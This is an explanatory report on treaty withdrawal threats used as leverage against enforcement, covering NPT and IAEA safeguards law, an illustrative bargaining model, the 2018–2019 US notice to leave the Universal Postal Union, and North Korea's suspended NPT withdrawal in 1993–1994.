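# Threats to leave a treaty as leverage against enforcement

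## Withdrawal clauses, enforcement and the threat to leave

On 9 September 2026 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Eleven days later Iranian lawmakers were pushing a bill to withdraw from the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges Iran to accept inspections, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026).

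Such a bill is an exit threat, meaning a statement or act by which a state signals that it will leave a treaty unless pressure on it stops. The pressure may consist of inspection demands, findings of non-compliance, court proceedings or sanctions. Pressure meant to make a member keep its obligations is enforcement pressure, and the states or bodies that apply it are the enforcers. Enforcers can respond broadly by giving way or by continuing enforcement despite the threat. They can give way by dropping, delaying or softening enforcement, or by offering the state something to stay.

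A state normally leaves a treaty in three stages: threat, formal notice and completed exit. A threat, whether a minister's remark or a bill before parliament, does not change the state's legal obligations. Formal notice of withdrawal starts a waiting period, during which those obligations continue. Under Article 68 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties, the state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. Exit is complete only when the waiting period ends.

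Iran has so far only threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 1 November 2026, its foreign minister repeated that the country was a member and upheld its commitments (Khatiri, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026). North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal that June, and left in 2003. Flatoff, in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026), says North Korea is the only state to have left, and calls its departure illegal because it did not give proper notice.

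### Why treaties allow exit

Withdrawal clauses are common in agreements on trade, human rights, the environment, intellectual property and arms control. In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) describes them as a lawful and public way for a state to end its obligations without anyone else's consent. He distinguishes sharply between withdrawal and breach. A state that breaks a treaty, often in secret, remains a member and is still bound by it. Withdrawal is announced in advance, which opens the state to scrutiny, and ends its future obligations once it takes effect.

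A later study, *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), treats exit clauses as tools for managing risk. No government can foresee how a treaty will work in twenty years, so joining is less risky if it knows it can leave. But easy exit weakens enforcement, because a member can enjoy a treaty's benefits while its duties are light and leave when somebody tries to hold it to them. The League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, had this problem in the decade before the Second World War, when Germany, Italy, Japan and several other members withdrew. Helfer notes that by leaving they avoided even the mild sanctions that the League had attempted. Those withdrawals are part of the reason why the UN Charter has no exit clause.

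The Vienna Convention sets the default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that withdraws on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

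Article 56 was a compromise, which Helfer traces to a disagreement inside the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the Convention. Gerald Fitzmaurice wanted a presumption against exit, with exceptions for treaties such as alliances and commercial agreements. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type. He would have let states leave trade treaties, alliances and the founding charters of international organisations, but kept treaties on boundaries, peace and disarmament in force indefinitely. The drafters settled on "intention" and "nature", terms that leave much room for dispute.

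In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could withdraw from it. The drafters had put an exit clause in a protocol to the covenant, so the Committee did not believe they had forgotten to put one in the covenant itself. The UN Secretary-General's view was that North Korea could leave only if every other party consented. The lack of an exit clause does not always keep a state from leaving, though. Indonesia purported to leave the UN in 1965, although the UN Charter has no such clause. Helfer reports that the departing states in such cases soon came back, accepted that they had only stopped participating for a while, and paid part of the dues for the time they had missed.

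Article 70 governs what a state still owes after leaving a treaty. Withdrawal ends the state's duty to perform the treaty from the date of exit, but does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose under it before then. A state therefore cannot erase an old violation by leaving. The parties can also agree that further duties will survive withdrawal, as they did in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court.

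Article 44 also requires a state that withdraws from a treaty to withdraw from all of it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. This raises the stakes of a threat to leave, because a government that objects only to inspections cannot lawfully drop the inspection article and keep the rest. A dispute over access to a single building can therefore put the state's membership in question.

### The exit clause of the NPT

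The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each of these members concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

Article X, paragraph 1, of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) allows a party to leave "if it decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

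Article X is a modest legal obstacle to a state that has made up its mind to leave. The words "if it decides" let the state judge for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, and no article of the treaty gives another party or body the power to overrule that judgement. The requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject matter sets some limit. A quarrel over fishing rights would not qualify, whereas a government could at least argue that an attack on its nuclear sites did. The state must also put its reasons on record with the UN Security Council, the only body that can impose worldwide sanctions. The Council then has three months to respond before the withdrawal takes effect, a quarter of the minimum notice under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention.

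### From inspection to sanctions

Enforcement of the NPT starts with routine inspection. Under the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, the template for safeguards agreements, the state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and inspectors check them with measurements, seals and cameras. The state has a say in most of this, and must consent to each inspector the IAEA proposes. On routine visits, inspectors may only go to "strategic points" fixed beforehand and look at specified records. They usually announce these visits a day or a week ahead, although the IAEA may make some without warning.

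If the state's information does not satisfy the IAEA, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places outside the routine list. It must first consult the state, and it obtains the extra access "in agreement with" the state. A disagreement can go to arbitration. For a faster response, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, can declare an action essential and urgent and call on the state to take it without delay. The Board cannot force entry if the government still refuses to admit inspectors.

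However, blocking inspectors can itself give the Board grounds for a finding against a state. Article 19 of the standard agreement allows the Board to report a state when the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted, so the Board does not have to prove that a weapons programme exists. The IAEA's 2026 resolution on Iran lists the failure to provide requested information and access among the ways Iran had failed to remedy its non-compliance.

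Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out how cases reach the Security Council. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Because the article uses the word "shall" for the Board's report, VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on disarmament and non-proliferation, describes referral as an obligation. It counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022.

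The Board can choose when to act because the Statute sets no deadline. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the process into steps and notes that the last three can happen in sequence or together. In North Korea's case, the Board made its finding and its referral on the same day in April 1993. In Iran's, it found non-compliance on 12 June 2025, a date that The Express Tribune (2026) takes from the later resolution, and made the referral almost fifteen months afterwards. Such a gap gives both diplomacy and a threat to leave the treaty time to work, because the Board can still withhold the referral.

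The Board's own penalties are light. It can cut off IAEA assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency's General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures have little effect on a state that doesn't depend much on the agency's help. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Two of the five, Russia and China, voted against referring Iran to the Council in September 2026. The resolution still passed, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions according to Al-Monitor (2026), because no country has a veto on the Board.

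Until the Board makes its finding, the enforcers depend on the inspected state for nearly everything they learn. After the Board refers the case to the UN Security Council, they depend on agreement among the great powers, so a state can lose every vote at the IAEA in Vienna and face no new sanctions from the Council.

### What ends when a state leaves

Article 26 of the standard safeguards agreement keeps it in force as long as the state is a party to the NPT. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model from which negotiators work, contains the same provision. Leaving the NPT therefore ends, on the same day, the state's treaty promise not to build nuclear weapons and the inspectors' right under the safeguards agreement to look for signs that it is building them.

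Leaving the IAEA is a much smaller step than leaving the NPT. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that when North Korea gave up its IAEA membership in June 1994, the agency held that the safeguards agreement remained binding. North Korea disagreed and claimed that it no longer had to let the inspectors work. But the agreement depends on membership of the NPT, and North Korea had not completed its withdrawal from that treaty.

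Some constraints remain after a state leaves the NPT. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, the state is still responsible for earlier breaches, and nothing in the NPT's Article X stops the Security Council from acting on them. Some states also have older safeguards agreements that cover particular facilities. The standard NPT safeguards agreement suspends these only while it is in force, so on its wording they could revive after an exit. North Korea signed one in 1977, but it covered only two research installations and would have left out most of the country's later nuclear complex. Leaving can also restrict trade, because Article III of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. This would soon affect a country that runs imported reactors on imported fuel, but might have little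 effect on one that mines and enriches its own uranium.

None of this makes up for the loss of general inspection. An enforcer that pushes for access to one more site risks losing access to all of them, and the damage may outlast the dispute. Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored material is. Once that record breaks, they cannot easily rebuild it, even if the state later returns. How seriously enforcers should take the danger depends on whether the state would be better off outside the treaty, which is more a question of bargaining than of law.

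### Threats with other aims

Governments also threaten to leave treaties when they face no enforcement. Helfer borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that exit can be a way of gaining voice. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, taking its funding with it. It rejoined each after the organisation had changed in ways the United States wanted. Several Caribbean states left a human rights treaty and then tried to rejoin with a reservation on the death penalty. In these cases the state wanted membership on different terms.

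Other threats are mainly for an audience at home. A government may attack a treaty because an interest group or some voters dislike it, and may have no demand that the enforcers could meet. Softening an inspection or postponing a ruling would then do little to end the threat, since it is useful to the politician whatever the enforcers do. By contrast, a government that wants new terms can often get them through an amendment or a side agreement while enforcement continues. The best way to tell which kind of threat a state is making is probably to ask what would make it drop the threat, though an outsider can rarely be sure of the answer.

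Iran's case shows how these motives can overlap. An earlier withdrawal bill reached its parliament on 28 March 2026, more than five months before the referral, and Flatoff describes it as a response to American and Israeli military strikes. At the time, a spokesman for the parliament's national security commission complained that the treaty "has had no benefit for us", objecting to the bargain itself. By August and September, the spokesman for the parliament's presiding board was presenting exit as a way to counter American pressure, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, a Romanian news report. The government had nevertheless submitted five working papers to the NPT's 2026 review conference after the war broke out, which Flatoff took as a sign that it still meant to attend.

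## When a threat to leave is believed and when it pays

Enforcers facing an exit threat know what they want from the state and roughly what they would lose if it left, but they can't see how bad leaving looks to the government making the threat. A small model, devised for this report as an illustration, helps keep these quantities separate. Its numbers don't describe any real treaty.

### The enforcers' choice

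When a member state threatens to leave, the enforcers must decide whether to go ahead with an inspection or a sanction. If they do, the state can stay under enforcement and lose c, or leave and lose x. The loss x reflects the state's outside option, which is what it can expect if it leaves, compared with staying. It includes lost trade, sanctions and isolation, minus whatever the state gains from being free of the treaty. The state prefers to leave only if c is greater than x.

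The enforcers gain b if the state stays and enforcement works, and lose d if the state leaves. If they give way, nothing changes, which counts as zero. Let q be the probability they attach to exit. On average, going ahead is then worth

(1 − q)b − qd,

which is more than zero only if q is below b/(b + d).

If b is 2 and d is 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2. The enforcers would do better to give way even if they think the threat has only a one-in-four chance of being carried out. So a threat can work even when the enforcers think it is probably empty, if they have much more to lose from an exit than to gain from enforcement. If d falls to 3, perhaps because some inspections would continue after an exit, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the enforcers can accept a higher risk of exit.

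The probability q depends on what the enforcers believe about the state's costs. If c is 5 and they think x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, there is a 50% chance that x is below c, so q is 0.5, which is above both thresholds. If leaving also brought an assured penalty that added 4 to x, the state would leave only if its original x was below 1. Then q would drop to 0.1, and the enforcers could go ahead.

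This result depends on the penalty being assured. If the state thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will impose the penalty, it will count the penalty as 2, and q will be 0.3. That is too high when d is 8 but low enough when d is 3, so a doubtful penalty and a smaller loss can be enough together even when neither would be enough alone.

| Situation | q | Threshold | Average value of going ahead | Better choice for the enforcers |
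|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, d = 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −3 | Give way |
| No penalty, d = 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | Give way |
| Assured penalty of 4, d = 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | Go ahead |
| Doubtful penalty of 4, d = 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1 | Give way |
| Doubtful penalty of 4, d = 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Go ahead |

These calculations do not include what the state says. Any government that faces a cost c would like the enforcers to give way, whether its x is 1 or 9, so any of them might threaten to leave if making the threat does it no harm. The enforcers therefore learn very little about x from such a threat.

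### What the model leaves out

Enforcers can usually ask for less than their full demand. If they scale down the whole demand, b and c shrink in proportion. When d is 8, this never helps, because going ahead loses on average however small the demand. When d is 3, any demand less than half the original has a positive value, although the gain is tiny. It works better to drop the part the government minds most, such as a visit to a military site, and keep the rest, such as the cameras at its enrichment plant. If that cuts c from 5 to 1 but b only from 2 to 1.5, q falls to 0.1 and going ahead is worth 0.55, even when d is 8.

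The model also leaves out other members, who may learn from a concession that threats work and make their own. If the enforcers expect to lose 3 in later disputes as a result, giving way is worth −3 instead of zero, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to (2 + 3)/10, or 0.5. But other members can also follow a state out of the treaty, which would make d larger and caution more attractive. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger in general, but it probably depends on how many other members have grievances of their own.

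A third omission is reputation. A state that threatens to leave, faces enforcement anyway and then stays has shown that its x was above c, so the enforcers should doubt its next threat. But they learn this only by enforcing. If they give way, they never find out whether the state would have left. The value of x can also change. A country that has built its own fuel industry since its last empty threat may mean the next one.

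Finally, the model takes the treaty as given, but governments can foresee exit when they negotiate. In *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, Richardson and Stähler (2018) modelled two countries that agree how much weight each will give to the other's welfare. After learning how well the agreement suits them, either can leave. Richardson and Stähler found that the possibility of exit lowers the best initial degree of cooperation, but that the countries should still agree to enough cooperation that one of them might later want to leave.

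### Voice and the outside option

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) examines how people respond to decline in firms, organisations and states. A dissatisfied member can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Complaints may have more influence when the listener knows that the member could leave.

Helfer points out that a state that leaves a treaty gives up much of its voice, because it can no longer send delegates to the treaty's conferences or place its nationals on the bodies that monitor compliance. A government that only threatens to leave keeps its seat and can still use other states' fear of its exit. Helfer sees the waiting period after a notice of withdrawal as a chance to do this, since the state can press for new terms without having to follow through. He expects powerful states to bargain more successfully because their departure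 would hurt others more, which in the model is a larger d. At the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the whole package of new obligations or do without two very large trading partners.

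How much a state loses by leaving depends partly on what the treaty provides. Members of a trade agreement can reserve its lower tariffs for one another, so a state that leaves loses them. Helfer argues that this can keep members from leaving even when the exit clause makes leaving easy. A treaty that protects the climate benefits everyone, including a country that has left and stopped contributing. Exit threats should therefore be more credible under climate treaties than under trade agreements, other things being equal. The NPT provides both kinds of benefit. A state that leaves puts its nuclear imports at risk, but it still benefits if its neighbours continue to forgo nuclear weapons.

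Other governments can raise x with penalties from outside the treaty, such as trade sanctions or the loss of military aid, but they have to agree on the penalties, and each would rather leave the burden to others. Helfer gives the example of the international whaling convention, which whaling states left or threatened to leave more than a dozen times. American law authorised trade sanctions against states that ignored the whaling commission's rules, even if they had left. According to the studies Helfer cites, the United States never imposed those sanctions on a whaling state, because it had more important business with countries such as Japan and Russia. He thinks outside sanctions are a greater danger when the stakes are very high, and quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, who said that leaving the NPT "does not get them off the hook of the Security Council". But a state with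 a friend among the Council's permanent members will discount the penalty, as in the doubtful cases in the table.

The best statistical evidence on outside options concerns bilateral investment treaties, which let foreign investors sue a host government before international tribunals. In *Constraints and Incentives in the Investment Regime*, Huikuri (2022) argues, citing earlier work by the political scientist Jonathan Slapin, that a state can credibly threaten to leave once its alternatives look better than the treaty's terms. On her reading of Slapin, the dissatisfied state has bargaining power because it will leave unless the others adjust the terms to suit it.

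Alternatives are hard to observe, so Huikuri measured how far the initially weaker partner's economy had caught up with the stronger one's since they signed. Her data cover 2,623 treaties between 1962 and 2019. The more the weaker partner had caught up, the more lawsuits against it affected the chance that a treaty would end or be renegotiated. Grievance alone often did not lead a country to end or renegotiate a treaty. Argentina had faced 62 reported cases, more than any other country, yet it had terminated none of its treaties and renegotiated only one. Ecuador denounced many treaties between 2008 and 2010 but at that stage kept its treaty with the United States, although that treaty had produced many of the disputes.

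These results support the emphasis on x, but they do not test exit threats directly. The data cover terminations and renegotiations, so they leave out threats that led to neither. Relative GDP is also a rough measure of a government's alternatives. An investment treaty has two parties, with no inspectorate and no other members who might copy a successful threat.

A state can formally leave a treaty as a bargaining move. Huikuri (2021), in *Withdrawing from International Regimes*, calls this "strategic exit" when the state intends to negotiate a new treaty later, and says that the choice between this and other courses depends on how much each partner values the relationship. Indonesia, for example, ended its 2005 investment treaty with Singapore in 2016, and the two countries signed a new one in 2018 (Wu 2024, *Strategized Exit*). Most investment treaties have a sunset clause that continues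 to protect existing investments after one side terminates the treaty. This is a surviving obligation, a duty that still binds a state after it leaves. Indonesia's lasted ten years, so Singapore's investors kept their protection while the governments negotiated. The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT has no sunset clause.

### Making a threat credible

Bluffing is possible because each side knows its own bottom line better than the other side does. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats this as a normal feature of negotiations between states, which must bargain over the terms of a deal and then enforce it. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time find it easier to enforce an agreement, since each can punish cheating later. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with the result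 for years. Likewise, a government that expects today's inspection to set the pattern for the next twenty years has good reason to resist it hard.

A government could show that its x is low by sending a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a situation in which their own public will punish them if they back down, or they can sink costs by spending money beforehand, for instance on mobilising troops.

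Tying hands changes the state's later choice. If a president has vowed on television never to admit the inspectors, the state might lose an extra 3 by backing down, on top of the 5 it loses from enforcement. It would then leave whenever x was below 8, and q would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A law that orders withdrawal can have the same effect. Formal notice does too, to some extent, because the state will leave when the waiting period ends unless the government publicly changes its mind.

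In theory, a sunk cost shows how serious a government is without changing what it will want to do next, because the money is gone whether the state leaves or stays. Preparations for leaving a treaty rarely fit this description. A country that stockpiles fuel or builds its own enrichment plant spends money in advance, but it also makes life outside the treaty easier and so lowers x. Enforcers should probably take such preparations more seriously than speeches, both because the spending shows seriousness and because the preparations make leaving easier.

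In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A government that ties its hands over a treaty similarly risks having to leave when it would have preferred to stay. Fearon calls it a puzzle that leaders do bluff in practice. One likely reason is that governments often commit themselves only partly. Parliament can debate a withdrawal bill while the foreign minister assures other countries that the state remains a member, so that neither leaving nor staying would embarrass the government much. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's two and finds in experiments that each of the four improves credibility when its costs are high.

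### The promise to stop

A state that threatens to leave a treaty must convince the enforcers that it will leave, and also that it will stay and behave if they give way. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied this problem among governments that used the possibility of building nuclear weapons to win concessions from the United States. He examined threats to build a bomb, which a government can make without mentioning the NPT, but a threat to leave the NPT gets much of its force from the same fear that the government will build one.

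Volpe argues that as a country gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more credible, but its promise to stop becomes harder to believe. A country with hardly any nuclear technology can easily promise restraint, but its threat isn't frightening. Once a government has come far and spent so much, others doubt that it would give everything up. To persuade them, it would have to make a large sacrifice, such as dismantling plants or accepting very intrusive inspection, and it may lose more by doing so than the concession is worth. Volpe calls the stage between these two extremes a "sweet spot". In his case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, it coincided with the ability to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.

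The bargaining model can include this trade-off by adding r, the probability that the state will leave even after the enforcers give way. Giving way then loses them rd on average, and they should enforce if q is below (b + rd)/(b + d). With b at 2, d at 8 and q at 0.5, they do better to give way only if r is less than 0.375. A state can therefore undermine its own threat by seeming too determined to leave, because enforcers who think it will leave whatever they do have no reason to give way.

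Governments have used this leverage for many purposes. Volpe says that Japanese officials threatened to keep an unrestricted civil nuclear programme while pressing for the return of Okinawa, and that Italian officials did the same to get more military help through NATO. In 2003, Libya traded away its secretly developed centrifuges for relief from sanctions. According to New Books Network's summary of his 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe later added West Germany and Iran and reached the same conclusion about the sweet spot. These are still only a handful of cases, and it can be hard to tell whether a government won a concession with its nuclear programme or with something else, such as its value as an ally. The threat-assurance trade-off seems better established than the exact location of the sweet spot.

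### The US notice to leave the Universal Postal Union

In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that sets the rules for mail between countries. The dispute was over the fees that one country's postal service pays another to deliver its letters and small packets. *Trump's Latest Salvo in His Trade War With China* (Dobush, 2018) reported that the system let Chinese retailers send small packages to the United States very cheaply, and that US officials estimated it cost the US Postal Service about $170 million to $300 million a year.

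Complaining had achieved little. In the Postal Regulatory Commission's *White House Announcement on Universal Postal Union* (2018), the head of the US postal regulator said that the system had worried the American government since the Reagan administration in the 1980s and that little had changed. On 17 October 2018 the White House said that reform had not gone far enough, that it wanted the United States to set its own "self-declared" rates by 1 January 2020, and that the State Department would file notice to withdraw. The union received the notice the same day, and the withdrawal was to take effect one year later, according to the Universal Postal Union's *Statement of UPU Deputy Director General Pascal Clivaz* (2018).

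The members used most of that year. According to a Universal Postal Union timeline, the union's governing council put forward three proposals in April 2019, and by June enough members had voted by post to call an Extraordinary Congress. When the congress met in Geneva on 24 September, it rejected the first proposal, Option B, by 78 votes to 57, as Supply Chain Dive (2019) reported. The Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries narrow options on remuneration rates by rejecting Option B* describes the two that remained. Option A would have kept something close to the existing system but raised rates faster. Option C would have phased in self-declared rates between 2021 and 2025.

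The next day the congress adopted a compromise, Option V, by acclamation. Countries that import more than 75,000 metric tons of mail and parcels a year could set their own rates from July 2020, and others could follow later. The Universal Postal Union's *Factsheet* (2019) adds that the deal limited how much rates could rise each year, to protect buyers and sellers abroad. The United States therefore got its main demand, but with limits and six months after its own deadline. The Universal Postal Union's *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union* (2019) records that the United States had revoked its notice by 15 October. The withdrawal would have taken effect two days later.

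The notice probably sped up the reform a good deal, but it was not the only cause. Members already revisited these rates at every regular congress and had planned some increases. Several other countries had complained that the fees did not cover their costs. In the Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates*, the director general spoke of having averted the possible exit of one member and of "many other disappointed countries".

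In the model's terms, the United States had a low x because it could expect to set its own delivery charges if it left, and the other members faced a high d because they would have lost the agreed terms for sending mail to a very large market. The promise to stay was also easy to trust, because the United States wanted a particular change in the rates, had no obvious reason to leave once it had that change, and could be seen by everyone to withdraw the letter.

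The United States wanted a new rule and was not resisting enforcement of an existing one. The other members could meet it partway on the rates, the starting date and the yearly limits. They also changed the rule for every country that qualified, so other members with the same complaint gained too. By contrast, if the IAEA dropped an inspection because one state had threatened to leave the NPT, the rule would stay the same and only that state would escape it. The other members would gain nothing and would have less assurance that the state was keeping its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

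## North Korea's suspended withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993–1994

In early 1993 the IAEA wanted North Korea to let inspectors into two buildings. This dispute left less room for compromise than the one between the United States and the postal union, whose members could agree to rates between the two sides' positions.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying it with power reactors. The reactors never arrived. The treaty gave North Korea eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that the government tried to set political conditions first, and that the agreement took effect nearly five years late, on 10 April 1992. (DPRK stands for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, the country's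 official name.) By then, according to Dembinski (1995), in *North Korea, IAEA Special Inspections, and the Future of the Nonproliferation Regime*, the United States had announced that it would soon remove its last nuclear weapons from South Korea. The United States and South Korea also called off Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise, for 1992.

### The missing plutonium

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and plants. The list included a small reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory". The laboratory was a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korean officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said they had separated it from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990.

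The inspectors checked this account by comparing the plutonium with the waste from the process. If both came from the same fuel in the same run, their compositions should have matched, but they didn't. The inspectors also collected tiny particles that remained inside the plant after an earlier cleaning. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. Dembinski reports that the samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

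North Korea had therefore probably made more plutonium than it had declared, but the samples could not show how much more. In January 1993 an IAEA team told the government that the undeclared amount might be "grams or kilograms", according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). American officials suspected that North Korea had shut down the small reactor in 1989 for long enough to replace all its fuel. The removed fuel could have yielded about 15 kilograms of plutonium, enough for two bombs.

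Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste, which could have helped settle the question. American satellite images showed two structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. North Korea had left them off its list, and somebody had planted trees to disguise them. IAEA officials had briefly visited one of the sites in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had another floor below ground. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on a third party's information. The IAEA replied that military control did not exempt a site from inspection.

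On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, formally asked for a special inspection of both sites. The Board endorsed his request on 25 February without a vote. It declared access "essential and urgent" and told him to report back within a month.

The agency had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, and its request to visit the two buildings was its first attempt to use its power of special inspection at an undeclared site. If North Korea could refuse, other governments would know that they could probably refuse too. The North Korean government argued that the United States would "demand the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow". Both sides were treating the visit as a precedent, which made it harder for either to give in.

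### Three months' notice

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March 1993. It blamed the revival of Team Spirit, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the IAEA Board's demand to inspect its military sites. It declared that its position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA secretariat returned to "independence and impartiality". The notice was also an offer to stay in the treaty on certain terms, but these were vague enough for North Korea to decide for itself when the United States and the IAEA had met them.

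In a statement that appears in a United Nations document, governments that had given North Korea nuclear security assurances questioned whether its reasons for withdrawing were "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject, as Article X requires. However, they had no power to reject the notice of withdrawal.

The IAEA went ahead with enforcement. On the day of the announcement, Blix wrote that the safeguards agreement would remain in force until a withdrawal took effect, and that he still wanted to send inspectors. Four days later, North Korea refused to receive any inspection team. On 1 April, the Board found that North Korea was not complying with the agreement, declared that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons, and reported the case to the Security Council.

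The Council responded on 11 May with resolution 825, which it adopted by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement but attached no penalty. Dembinski attributes the lack of a penalty to China, which had pressed the Council not to mention sanctions. The United States was meanwhile gathering support for sanctions in case North Korea left the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty*, but a Chinese veto was possible.

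American and North Korean diplomats began talks in New York on 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal was due to take effect. Robert Gallucci, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and Kang Sok Ju, a vice foreign minister, the North Korean. The American note-taker described the last two days in Quinones (2008), *VOA Note #13*. Washington feared that other countries would follow North Korea out and that the treaty might unravel. Kang stalled in the hope of a better offer. Gallucci held to his position, and by the end of 10 June Kang had gained nothing beyond what the Americans had offered that morning.

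The United States wanted North Korea to remain in the NPT, but North Korea would not cancel its notice of withdrawal. Li Yong-ho, a member of the North Korean delegation, suggested that North Korea could "suspend" the withdrawal instead. The DPRK and United States' *Joint Statement* (1993) was issued on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In it, North Korea announced that it had unilaterally decided to suspend its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". The two governments agreed to continue their dialogue and agreed on principles that included assurances against the threat and use of force, and the impartial application of full safeguards.

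After the press conference, Kang told Gallucci privately that the North Korean military would never accept special inspections and would use any mention of them to block progress. Quinones, who was taking notes, recalls that Gallucci agreed not to use the term in any future statement or agreement. Quinones wrote this account fifteen years later, but it fits the text of the 1994 agreement, which does not contain the words "special inspection".

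President Clinton's *Statement on Nuclear Nonproliferation Talks With North Korea* (1993) called the suspension "a first but vital step." The Christian Science Monitor's *N. Korea Backs Off Break* (1993) gave his administration credit but pointed out that it had kept North Korea in the treaty without stopping the country's weapons work. Gallucci and Kang both told reporters that they had not solved the inspection problem.

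Suspending the notice suited North Korea better than either leaving the treaty or cancelling the notice. North Korea avoided the sanctions that might have followed an exit, and it could claim that it was only a day away from leaving. If it had cancelled the notice, it would have needed to give another three months' warning before leaving.

### Limited inspections and the unloaded fuel

North Korea did not return to ordinary inspections. It let the IAEA service cameras and seals at its declared plants, but only to preserve what it called the "continuity of safeguards". The agency demanded that North Korea fully implement its safeguards agreement. In December 1993 Blix told the Board that this limited work no longer gave any meaningful assurance that the declared plants were being used for peaceful purposes.

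The Clinton administration was divided over how to respond. According to Dembinski, the State Department doubted that North Korea had a bomb and thought that a freeze would buy time for the regime to change. The Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA believed that North Korea already had enough plutonium for about two bombs and would grow more dangerous. The State Department prevailed in late 1993, and the administration began to offer limited rewards for limited concessions on inspections.

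Getting a full inspection team into the country also took an American ultimatum and some visible military preparations. The team arrived on 1 March 1994. North Korea then denied it some of the agreed access, and the inspectors found a broken seal in the reprocessing plant. The Board sent the case back to the Security Council on 21 March, and ten days later the Council again asked North Korea to let the inspectors finish.

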